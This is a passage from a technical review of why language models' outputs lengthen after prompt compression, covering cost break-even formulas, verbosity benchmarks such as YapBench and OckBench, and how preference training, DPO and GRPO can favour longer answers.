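Two models can have the same average expansion for different reasons. Suppose both answer 100 prompts with 20 tokens each. After the prompts change, five of model A's outputs reach the output cap and the rest stay at 20 tokens, while all of model B's outputs grow to 70 tokens.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means, cap of 1,024 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
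| Ratio of means, cap of 4,096 | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Ratio of medians | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 99th percentile, cap of 1,024 | 1,024 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Share of outputs at the cap | 5% | 0% |

The mean output length determines the bill. The median describes the usual output but doesn't reflect model A's problem at all. That problem shows up in the high percentiles and in the share of outputs that reach the cap, and it matters to anyone who has to keep waiting times short.

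Combining results from several benchmarks into one figure also requires choosing how to average them. DeepSeek's expansion ratios in Johnson's second study were 56.4, 5.2 and 11.4. Adding up the average lengths before dividing gives 1,835.8 / 103.0 = 17.8, the ratio of means. The mean of the three ratios is 24.3, and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 15.0. For GPT-4o-mini, all three methods give between 1.8 and 1.9. The gap between the two models is therefore about eightfold by the geometric mean, nearly tenfold by the ratio of means and thirteenfold by the mean of ratios.

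The ratio of means measures the change in total use, and it gives most weight to benchmarks with long outputs. The mean of ratios gives most weight to the benchmark with the shortest original answers, here MBPP. Kaiser and colleagues avoid a similar average in their measure of correct answers per token, because a few short, lucky successes could dominate it. The mean of ratios also depends on the direction of the comparison. If we divide the original length by the new one instead, the three ratios average 0.099, which implies a tenfold expansion rather than a 24-fold one. The geometric mean gives a 15-fold expansion in either direction.

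Averaging the logarithm of length amounts to using the geometric mean, so a few very long outputs no longer determine the result. Du and colleagues use a logarithm in their score for this reason, since output lengths are skewed and can range from a few tokens to tens of thousands. But the logarithm is undefined for an empty output, and the geometric mean can't be used for a budget. For model A above, it gives an expansion of only 1.2, while the number of output tokens to pay for rises by a factor of 3.5.

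### How much expansion cancels the saving

Whether an expansion matters financially depends on the lengths and prices involved. Let I be the number of input tokens before compression, O the number of output tokens, and k the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. In units of the input price, a request costs I + kO. After compression to a share r of the prompt, with expansion ratio e, it costs rI + ekO. The two are equal when

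e = 1 + (1 − r) × I / (k × O)

Compression costs more than leaving the prompt alone when the expansion exceeds this break-even value. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* applies the formula to the Claude trial, where I = 107, O = 916 and k = 5. The break-even value is 1.012 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.2, it is 1.019, so a 2% increase in output length cancels the saving from removing four-fifths of the prompt.

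The prompt originally accounted for only 2.3% of the cost, so halving it (r = 0.5) could save little more than 1%. The reported saving was nevertheless 27.9%, almost all of which must come from shorter outputs. At r = 0.2, the confidence interval for the expansion ratio extends far below and far above the break-even value, so the trial's results cannot establish whether heavy compression saves money on such tasks.

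When the prompt is long and the answer is short, the answer can grow much more before shortening the prompt stops saving money. If a 10,000-token document produces a 500-token summary and k is again 5, halving the document saves money until the summary triples in length. A new tokeniser that increases input and output token counts by the same proportion raises the bill but does not change the break-even value.

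The formula also works for energy if k is the energy per output token divided by the energy per input token, which Johnson takes to be 3. But token counts are only a rough guide to energy. When Johnson measured a small open model on rented hardware, the shortest prompts reduced total tokens by 17.4% but energy by only 4.8%.

For models with hidden reasoning, O has to be the billed length. The yes/no questions in *CAVEWOMAN* averaged 117 tokens, and at the paper's prices for GPT-5.4, an output token costs eight times as much as an input token (k = 8). If O counts only the 56 visible tokens, it seems that outputs could grow by 13% before halving the question stopped saving money, but with the 198 billed tokens, the limit is less than 4%.

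## Usual answer length across providers and how training sets it

The expansion ratio divides by the length of a model's usual answer to the intact prompt, so the same increase in tokens gives a larger ratio when that answer is short. Adding 200 tokens to a 20-token answer gives a ratio of 11, while adding them to a 200-token answer gives a ratio of 2.

### Visible answers to simple questions

Borisov and colleagues collected 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough and wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each. Their benchmark, YapBench, scores a response by its surplus characters:

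YapScore = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the response and B is the length of the minimal answer, both in characters. For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal answer is "George Orwell", so B is 13 and a 60-character response scores 47.

Sixty of the prompts, such as "help", a row of emoji or the number 42, contain almost nothing to answer and call for a brief request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions with a single short answer, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median surpluses in these three categories. Because the index uses medians, an occasional enormous answer does not worsen a model's score.

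Borisov and colleagues sent the prompts through the host OpenRouter without a system prompt, at temperature 0 where the service allowed it. They tested 62 models, 14 of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 76 entries. They did not check whether answers were correct, because they considered the questions trivial for almost any current model.

The least verbose entry was GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, with 23 surplus characters. The most verbose was GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, with 1,427, or 63 times as many. The 95% confidence interval for GLM-4.5's count extends almost 500 characters either way. Half of the entries had more than 274 surplus characters, or around 45 words.

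Newer models were slightly more verbose. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and score was 0.21, so the date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend.

Even when two models have almost the same overall score, which one is more verbose can depend on the type of prompt. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5 have YapIndex scores of 98 and 101. But Grok's median surplus was 263 characters on factual questions and GPT-5's was 8.5, while on the nearly empty prompts Grok's was 27 and GPT-5's was 272.5.

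### Differences within and between companies

The full leaderboard makes it possible to compare models from the same company. The table covers the eight companies with at least four entries.

| Company | Entries | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4 | 70 | 112 | 285 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | 21 | 23 | 116 | 270 | 11.9 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 97 | 282 | 401 | 4.1 |
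| Google | 10 | 195 | 304 | 540 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 4 | 313 | 329 | 351 | 1.1 |
| Mistral | 4 | 361 | 417 | 449 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 260 | 422 | 800 | 3.1 |
| Z.AI | 4 | 66 | 671 | 1,427 | 21.5 |

The medians differ sixfold between companies, but OpenAI's models differ twelvefold among themselves and Z.AI's differ 21-fold. Half of the variation in the logarithm of the score is between companies and half is within them, calculated as for Johnson's expansion ratios above. Eight groups would differ somewhat by chance, and adjusting for that lowers the between-company share to about 44%.

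Knowing which company made an untested model therefore helps somewhat in guessing how verbose it is, more for Meta or Mistral than for Z.AI, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was less verbose than 14 of OpenAI's 21 entries, even though Anthropic's median is more than twice OpenAI's.

The leaderboard also includes two model names from Johnson's studies. DeepSeek-Chat scored 346 and GPT-4o-mini 183, so DeepSeek's usual surplus was 1.9 times as large. In Johnson's second study, however, DeepSeek wrote slightly less than GPT-4o-mini in response to full programming prompts (18 tokens against 22 on MBPP). The MBPP prompts asked for only the code, which may well be enough to reverse the order of two models. DeepSeek is not generally terse, so its 56-fold expansion started from an answer that was short because of the task.

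On YapBench's nearly empty prompts, DeepSeek-Chat's median surplus was 142 characters, or about two sentences, so a lack of information alone does not usually make this model write a thousand tokens. But an emoji is a very different input from a programming request with its end cut off. Borisov and colleagues also associate the name DeepSeek-Chat with DeepSeek-V3, which may not be the snapshot Johnson used.

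### Reasoning length

YapBench doesn't count reasoning, which can be far longer than the visible answer. In one of its examples, OLMo 3.1 32B Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the prompt "1" with more than 300 words of reasoning and then an eight-word offer of help. The reasoning repeatedly mentioned a system prompt, although Borisov and colleagues had sent none, so the host or the model's own prompt template may have added one.

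Switching reasoning on changed the visible surplus by less than 10% in 10 of the 14 models tested both ways, perhaps in some cases because the switch had no effect. Among the other four, Qwen-Plus's surplus rose from 267 characters to 800, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 426 to 215.

Reasoning usually adds much more to the bill than the visible text does. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) analysed 151 combinations of model and benchmark in *The Reasoning Tax* and found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost when reasoning was on.

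Du and colleagues counted reasoning and answer together on the 200 problems of their benchmark, OckBench. The table shows some of their 37 results.

| Model and setting | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning effort "none" | 260 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 4,692 | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 13,271 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,263 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,068 | 44% |
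| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28,582 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7,481 | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 42,243 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 83,585 | 82.5% |

Changing only the effort setting of GPT-5.5 multiplied its output 51-fold, about twice the 26-fold gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 that Du and colleagues highlight. Output also grew 27-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but the low accuracy of Opus 4.5 suggests that it ran with little or no reasoning. If so, this difference is also mostly due to settings. Comparing two providers' models at their default settings therefore reflects the companies' choices of default as much as the models themselves.

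The choice of problems also widens the gaps. Du and colleagues began with a larger pool, dropped problems that nearly all or nearly none of their test models could solve, and kept those on which output length varied most from model to model. That is a sensible way to find which models waste tokens, but the same models would probably differ less in length on ordinary problems.

How two models compare in output length also depends on the difficulty of the problems. GPT-5.2 used more tokens as problems became harder, while Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 on nearly all of them. The gap between these two would therefore be much larger on a test with easy problems than on one with hard problems.

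A smaller model can produce longer output than a larger one. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 116,222 tokens and solved 21.5% of the problems, while the largest, with 397 billion parameters, averaged 26,178 tokens and solved 67.5%.

*THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026), a narrower test, also found large differences in token use among six models given 293 thermodynamics problems with reasoning at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 12,000 tokens per question when looking up properties of water and other fluids, and 53,000 when analysing complete engine or refrigeration cycles. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 stayed below 3,000 throughout. On the hardest problems, Opus scored 93.6%, Gemini 87.5% and Grok 80.4%.

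Düzkar puts the gap between Opus and Gemini on these problems at about 20-fold. Part of that gap may arise because the count includes reasoning tokens only where the service reported them. In the results of Du and colleagues, who took their counts from the companies' usage figures, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is ninefold. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

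The most recent figures are from August 2026. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about a hundred short tests, such as decoding a word or naming a bird in a photograph, repeatedly over two weeks. Cohere's Command A+ averaged more than 10,000 output tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2 more than 3,000. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 mini averaged fewer than 1,000.

The prompts in these tests called for an answer without explanation, so almost all of a 10,000-token output must be reasoning or a failure to follow the instruction. The extra tokens did not improve accuracy much. Command A+ was right 47% of the time, and Kimi K2 was about as accurate as Fable 5, which used less than a third as many tokens.

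A model with less verbose visible answers can still produce longer reasoning. In YapBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had less than half the visible surplus of Gemini 2.5 Pro (211 characters against 540), but in the tests by Du and colleagues it produced 1.7 times as many total tokens as Pro. Different parts of training can influence visible length and reasoning length, so the two need separate explanations.

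### How preference training rewards length

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text and then on example answers, from which it learns roughly where an answer should end. Most then train it further on raters' preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they choose, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

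If raters have a slight liking for long answers, these steps can amplify it. The usual reward model assumes that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model then fits their choices best if it scores the longer one higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

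Reinforcement learning raises the model's score but also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal solution makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. With β = 0.1, a score lead of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference, multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that used to write the two answers equally often would now write the longer one 98% of the time. Real training does not reach the ideal solution, but it can still turn a 60% preference into a much stronger one.

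There is good evidence that reward models give longer answers higher scores, for which Borisov and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2023). Borisov and colleagues also cite Chiang and Lee (2024), who used arithmetic questions that already contained the answers. Models trained with human feedback still wrote out long calculations and sometimes made mistakes in them.

A preference for length isn't always an error. Hu and colleagues (2024), also in that review, argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. But when Dubois and colleagues (2024) corrected an automatic judge's verdicts for length, its rankings agreed better with those from people's votes in an online comparison of chatbots. The judge seems to have favored length more than people did, so developers who replace human raters with such a judge may get longer answers than their users want.

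Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises

−ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. The probability that the model now gives an answer is π, that probability before this stage is π₀, and σ is the S-shaped function from the reward model's formula. DPO has the same ideal solution, so it would also move the model in the example above towards 98% long answers.

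DPO can also favor length because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. Raising the probability of every token by 1% adds about 2.0 to the logarithm for a 200-token answer but only 0.5 for a 50-token one. When the preferred answer is the longer one, small changes to many tokens can satisfy the formula even if they don't improve the answer. Borisov and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 for the observation that DPO can lengthen responses.

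This explains why preference training can make a model verbose, but not why one company's model is more verbose than another's. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-turbo with human feedback too, and it had the lowest score in YapBench. To explain those differences, we would need to know what each company's raters preferred and how strongly the company corrected for length.

### Reinforcement learning and long wrong answers

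For reasoning, developers often use tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model generates a group of G answers to each question, and every answer i gets a reward r_i, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then computes how far that reward lies from the group's average:

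A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training increases the following quantity, which in the full version also includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier model:

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/|o_i|) × Σ_t min(ρ_it × A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

|o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. ρ_it is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one, and the clip keeps this ratio from having any further effect once it moves too far from 1. At the start of an update ρ is 1, so each token in answer i has a weight of A_i / |o_i|, apart from the constant 1/G. A positive weight makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

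Suppose a group contains four answers, two right and two wrong. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token, original GRPO | Weight per token, fixed divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
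| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

When a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer are equally wrong, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. This includes the end-of-sequence token, so training discourages stopping after 100 tokens more strongly than stopping after 1,000. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer.

Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones. The net effect depends on how often the model is right, so GRPO should lengthen outputs most on questions the model usually gets wrong. If every answer in a group is wrong, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that question.

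Corrected versions remove the division by each answer's own length. One, Dr. GRPO, uses a fixed divisor, as in the last column of the table. This removes the smaller per-token penalty for long wrong answers, but it doesn't reward brevity, so a developer who wants shorter answers has to add that to the reward.

### Length penalties

Du and colleagues tried this with a reasoning model of 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They used GRPO with a method called DIET, which computes one A for correctness and another for length and then combines them:

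A_i′ = A_i(correctness) − α × A_i(length)

With α = 0.5 and values of +1 or −1 for each part, a short right answer gets 1.5, a long right answer 0.5, a short wrong answer −0.5 and a long wrong answer −1.5. The method raises α to as much as 0.5 for questions the model usually gets right and lowers it to nearly 0 for hard ones, so the model can still reason at length when it needs to. Computing the two parts separately matters because the spread of the correctness rewards changes with difficulty, and a length penalty mixed in with them would be too strong for some questions and too weak for others.

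Average output on the benchmark's mathematics problems fell by 43%, from 41,415 tokens to 23,671. Accuracy went from 14.5% to 15.5%, a difference of one or two questions, so the shorter output did not noticeably harm it. But these figures only compare the model before and after this training. Without a second model trained the same way but without the penalty, we can't tell how much of the reduction the penalty caused.

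Another of their experiments required no training at all. Alibaba offers a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in a "Thinking" version for long reasoning and an "Instruct" version for direct answers. Du and colleagues averaged the weights of the two, 60% from Thinking and 40% from Instruct:

| Version | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 27,238 | 22.0% |
| Instruct | 11,859 | 13.5% |
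| 60:40 mixture | 12,092 | 20.0% |

If length had followed the proportions of the mixture, the mixed model's outputs would have averaged about 21,000 tokens. They were nearly as short as the Instruct version's, while accuracy stayed close to the Thinking version's. All three models have the same architecture and size, so the difference in length must come from the weights. This is stronger evidence that training sets output length than any comparison between companies, where architecture, size and training all change at once.

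Answer length can also change between releases from the same company. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had a YapIndex of 1,427, while its later GLM-4.7 had one of 66. A ranking of companies based on GLM-4.5 would have been badly wrong for GLM-4.7.

### Is DeepSeek's training or architecture responsible?

Johnson offers three "untested explanations" for why DeepSeek-Chat reacts so strongly to shortened prompts. They concern GRPO, the model's mixture-of-experts design and its compressed attention.

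According to Johnson's table of model specifications, the three models in the compression studies differ in both training method and size, so the studies can't show which difference explains their results. The table lists DeepSeek-Chat as a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. It lists Mistral-Large as a smaller mixture-of-experts model trained with DPO, and GPT-4o-mini as a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method.

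Some of the table's entries are also doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini, and Johnson says elsewhere that its architecture is presumed to be dense. The table lists Mistral Large as a mixture of eight experts, but Mistral released the 123-billion-parameter version as a dense model. If Johnson tested that version, the table no longer shows even the apparent pattern that both mixture-of-experts models expanded more than the dense one.

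Neither PPO nor GRPO has a brevity penalty in its formula, although Johnson suggests that PPO-based training has explicit brevity penalties that GRPO lacks. Both methods use rewards to update the model, and a developer can include a length penalty in the rewards of either, as Du and colleagues did with GRPO.

GRPO's division by answer length suggests a better version of this conjecture. If GRPO penalizes long wrong answers only lightly, a model might learn to keep writing when it has little chance of being right, as when a prompt is missing its task. This is plausible but indirect, because the training uses complete questions and nobody has shown that the habit carries over to incomplete ones. It must also account for DeepSeek's 18-token answers to intact MBPP prompts, which show that the model can be very brief when the prompt includes the task.

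In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. Johnson suggests that a shortened prompt could make the router pick experts that lead the text off topic.

Routing errors are unlikely within the prompt itself, because the compression method leaves the opening words unchanged. In models like DeepSeek-Chat, the computation for each word depends only on that word and those before it. The router should therefore pick the same experts for the kept words as it did in the full prompt, apart from tiny numerical differences. Any routing error would have to occur after the cut, when the model starts to write. By then the model is also missing the task, which would be enough to change the output of even a dense model.

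There is a little evidence on whether this architecture affects usual length. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, which Wani and colleagues list as dense, averaged 55,329 tokens. Its mixture-of-experts counterpart, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 57,655, only 4% more. The difference varied by subject, however. The second model wrote 2.4 times as much as the first on the science questions and slightly less on the other two subjects. Neither average is evidence about damaged prompts.

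To generate each new token, a model uses stored information about all the earlier ones. DeepSeek's models compress this information, which according to Johnson reduces the memory it takes up by 93%. Johnson suggests that a shortened prompt is then in effect compressed twice.

Shortening a prompt compresses it by removing words, while DeepSeek's method stores each word's information in fewer numbers. That method compresses each word of a nine-word prompt no more than each word of a thirty-word one, and the model stores the same information for the nine words in both cases. This explanation therefore works only if compressed storage does more harm when there is less to store, and Johnson gives no reason why it would.

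Kimi K2 helps test both architectural explanations because Moonshot built it on a design very close to that of DeepSeek-V3, with many experts and the same type of compressed attention. Yet it had the second-lowest score of all 76 entries in YapBench, 45 characters against 346 for DeepSeek-Chat. The architecture evidently does not determine how verbose a model is on intact prompts. Anyone with access to both models could easily test whether Kimi K2 also stays brief when the task is missing from a prompt.

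### What a comparison of training stages could show

Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has published versions of OLMo 2 saved after training on example answers, after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning. All have the same architecture and size.

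An experimenter would send the same full and shortened prompts to each checkpoint, with the same prompt template, temperature and a high output cap, and calculate the expansion ratio e. The effect of a stage is then

change = ln(e after the stage) − ln(e before the stage)

If reinforcement learning makes models sensitive to missing information, the ratio should jump at that stage. A jump after preference optimisation would suggest that the raters or DPO caused it instead. If the ratio is already high after training on example answers, neither later stage is needed to explain it. The experimenter should also report the lengths of answers to full and incomplete prompts separately, since a stage that only shortens answers to full prompts would also raise the ratio.

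A jump would show which stage was responsible but not why, because each stage also brings new data. To test the effect of dividing by length, researchers would have to train copies of one checkpoint with the original GRPO formula and with a fixed divisor, using the same questions and rewards. A third version, trained with a length penalty on complete prompts, would show whether the penalty also shortens answers to damaged prompts. Each version needs several training runs because two runs of the same method can produce somewhat different models.

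For DeepSeek, a first test of the cause requires no new training. DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat is a small model with both mixture-of-experts layers and compressed attention, and DeepSeek lists it as trained on example answers only, without reinforcement learning. If its outputs also become extremely long when the task is removed from an MBPP prompt, GRPO can't be a necessary cause. If they don't, the two architectural features aren't sufficient on their own, at least at that size.

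The larger DeepSeek-V3 would allow a closer test, because DeepSeek has released both the finished model and the base model from before any training on answers. The base model has not learned to answer a request and then stop, so it may run on after any prompt, complete or not. To use it as a control, an experimenter would first have to train it on a modest set of example answers, which is expensive for a model with 671 billion parameters. The resulting model would have the same architecture as the finished one but no GRPO, and any difference in how the two react to shortened prompts would have to come from the way DeepSeek trained the finished model.

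## How models respond when the prompt has lost information

When a request is incomplete, a model can ask what is missing, guess and answer briefly, or write a long text that covers several possible requests. Suppose these responses take 40, 20 and 800 tokens respectively. A model that writes the long text 5% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two averages about 69 tokens, while one that writes it 95% of the time averages about 762. The two models may be equally unsure what the user wants and still differ elevenfold in average length.

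### What the cut removes from an MBPP prompt

Johnson's example of an MBPP prompt begins "Write a Python function to solve this task. Only provide the code." It then gives the task, a function that adds two numbers, and ends with the marker "Code:". At r = 0.3, only "Write a Python function to solve" remains. According to Johnson, DeepSeek-Chat responded to such fragments at length, with elaborate template code and explanations.

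The cut removes both the task and the instruction to provide only the code. Losing the instruction could lengthen an answer even if the model knew exactly what to write. Johnson doesn't separate the two effects, but the results at r = 0.5 help to do so because, judging by the second study's prompt lengths, half a prompt still contains the whole instruction but almost none of the task.

| What remains of the MBPP prompt | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-Large |
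|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18 tokens | 22 | 36 |
| The instruction, almost none of the task (r = 0.5) | 298 | 28 | 86 |
| Neither (r = 0.3) | 1,020 | 39 | 168 |

In all three models, output grew when the prompt lost the task and grew again when it also lost the instruction. For DeepSeek, the first loss multiplied output length by 16 and the second by another 3.4, so the missing task seems to matter more. However, these figures come from the table with the impossible standard deviations, and a proper test would also include prompts that keep the task and lose only the instruction. If those prompts also produced long outputs, keeping four words of the prompt would prevent part of the expansion.

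### Instruction survival

To explain why MBPP prompts suffer more than HumanEval prompts, Johnson proposes a score called instruction survival, written Ψ. It divides a prompt into parts, gives each part a weight, and adds up the weights of the parts that survive the cut:

Ψ = Σ_j w_j × ψ_j, where ψ_j = 1 if b_j ≤ ⌊r × n⌋ and 0 otherwise

Here n is the length of the prompt, b_j is the position of the last token in part j, and w_j is that part's weight. The weights add up to 1. A part counts only if all of it survives.

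| Benchmark | Part of the prompt | Tokens | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Opening request | 1–8 | 0.15 |
| MBPP | Task | 9–20 | 0.70 |
| MBPP | "Code:" | 21–23 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval | Name and inputs of the function | 1–12 | 0.72 |
| HumanEval | Description with examples | 13–40 | 0.28 |

At r = 0.3, a 30-token MBPP prompt keeps 9 tokens. Only the opening request remains, so Ψ is 0.15. Johnson gives HumanEval a score of 0.72 because the function's name and inputs remain.

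Johnson assumed these weights rather than measuring them. Since only one part of each prompt counts as surviving, each score is the weight Johnson gave that part. Johnson acknowledges this but argues that MBPP would score far lower under any reasonable weights, because the cut destroys its task completely.

HumanEval actually scores lower than MBPP under the formula as printed. A HumanEval prompt of 33 tokens keeps 10 by Johnson's count, but the name and inputs take up 12. The formula therefore counts neither these nor the description as surviving, and Ψ is 0. Johnson's appendix states that "most of the signature" remains, but the formula gives no credit for part of a signature. A different rule that gave partial credit would score HumanEval at about 0.60 and MBPP at about 0.21. The mistake may also lie in the number 12, because the compression method counts words and the example that Johnson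 prints has only seven, which would fit.

Johnson hypothesizes that outputs grow gradually longer as Ψ falls, until Ψ drops below a threshold of about 0.35 and most outputs run to the cap. At r = 0.3, the three benchmarks have Ψ values of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.72, so any threshold between 0.15 and 0.41 would divide them in the same way. Johnson doesn't show how GSM8K's value of 0.41 was obtained.

The threshold fails when tested against the other retention ratios. Cutting an MBPP prompt to 50% or to 30% leaves the same single part intact, so Ψ is 0.15 in both cases, but DeepSeek averaged 298 tokens in one case and 1,020 in the other. Only 12% of the outputs for halved MBPP prompts reached the cap, although Ψ is below the threshold, compared with 45% for GSM8K at r = 0.3, where Ψ is above it.

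The score also cannot explain differences between models, because it depends only on the prompt. It is 0.15 for the MBPP prompts that drew 1,020 tokens from DeepSeek and 39 from GPT-4o-mini. The underlying idea, that expansion depends on how much of the task survives, is still reasonable. A better score would need no assumed weights and would measure how often a reader can recover the task from the remaining words.

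### Verbosity compensation

Johnson's hypothesis resembles what Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call verbosity compensation in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*. They use the term when a model that has been told to be concise gives an answer that could be shorter without losing information. They compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure.

The study tested 14 models, all now several generations old, on about 2,400 questions from five datasets. Every correct answer had at most three words. The prompt told the model to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if it could, and any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose. Llama-3-70B was the least verbose, with 13.6% of its answers over the limit, and Mistral-7B the most, with a reported 74.2%.

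The reported average of 74.2% for Mistral-7B is wrong. Its rates on the five datasets average 53.6%, as the table shows. For the average to be 74.2%, the rate on books and film scripts would have to be 144%. The error also raises the reported average for open models from about 37% to 40%, compared with 29% for closed models.

| Model | Research papers | Several documents | Books and film scripts | Answer buried in 30 documents | General knowledge | Average |
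|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 59% | 41% | 47% | 57% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 17% | 33% | 23% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 21% | 50% | 29% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 36% | 28% | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22% | 19% | 29% | 12% | 9% | 18% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar average verbosity rates, but GPT-4o was verbose more than twice as often as Claude on research papers, and Claude was verbose 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o on questions that draw on several documents. Testing on either dataset alone would have given a misleading comparison. The 50.4% rate that the paper's abstract gives for "GPT-4" is GPT-4o's rate on its worst dataset.

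Zhang and colleagues sorted verbose answers that were not fully correct into five types: vague answers, repetition of the question, lists of several candidates, unrequested detail and unnecessary formatting. One model, asked how large a dataset was, answered "It is very large" when the correct answer was 3,029. Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit. Like the long option, but on a smaller scale, this list covers several possible answers in case one is right.

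These rates measure how often an answer exceeds three tokens, so an answer of four tokens counts the same as one of 400. A model with a high rate may still add very little text on average. The rates can't be converted into expansion ratios or used to predict which model would write a thousand tokens.

### Why uncertainty could lengthen an answer

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four of the models. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words it produces. For the closed model, they measured how much repeated answers to the same question differed. In all four, uncertainty was higher for longer answers and rose sharply at around three tokens.

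They also found that the probabilities for the first token of an answer were flatter in their example of an uncertain response, meaning that no candidate stood out. An invented example shows how this could add words. Suppose a question asks for a number and the model runs at temperature 0, so it always picks the most likely token. A confident model gives "16.5" a probability of 80% and "The" 10%, so it writes the number and can stop. An uncertain model gives ten different numbers 7% each and "The" 15%. The numbers total 70%, but "The" is the most likely single token, so the model writes it and then has to finish the sentence.

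This explains a dozen extra tokens better than it explains a thousand. For a much longer output, the same thing would have to happen repeatedly, for example if the model then had to choose a task, an input format and an example without guidance. An output that never stops probably has another explanation.

The correlation doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the extra words. Difficult questions may lead to both uncertainty and longer answers. Consistent with this, verbose answers scored an average of 12 percentage points lower on the paper's accuracy measure, which checks how much of the correct answer a response contains. The measurements may also create part of the correlation, because unusual details in an answer can raise its perplexity, and longer answers have more places where repeated attempts can differ.

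Zhang and colleagues cut source texts to fit each model's context window, which allows a rough check on whether missing information makes a model verbose. The books and film scripts averaged about 70,000 words, so Llama-3-8B, with a window of about 8,000 tokens, received only a small part of a typical one. The research papers averaged about 4,100 words and would usually have fit. The model's verbosity rate was 33% on the books and scripts and 68% on the papers, but it should have been higher on the books and scripts if missing text made the model verbose. This is weak evidence because the questions differ in other ways too, but it suggests that losing part of a source text has a different effect from losing the request itself.

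A stronger test would change the uncertainty while keeping the question the same. For example, an experimenter could force an open model to begin its answer with a number and see whether the rest becomes shorter. Prompt-compression experiments come closer to this test than comparisons of easy and hard questions do, because they give the same model the same question with and without some of its words.

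### A 2025 test with three models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one such experiment in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*. They sent 1,000 question-answering tasks to three models, compressing the prompts with six published methods and also by deleting words at random. Most methods removed about half the text. The table shows average answer lengths in words.

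| Model | Full prompt | Average over seven methods | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.8 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.9 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 124.6 | 121.8 | 121.6 |

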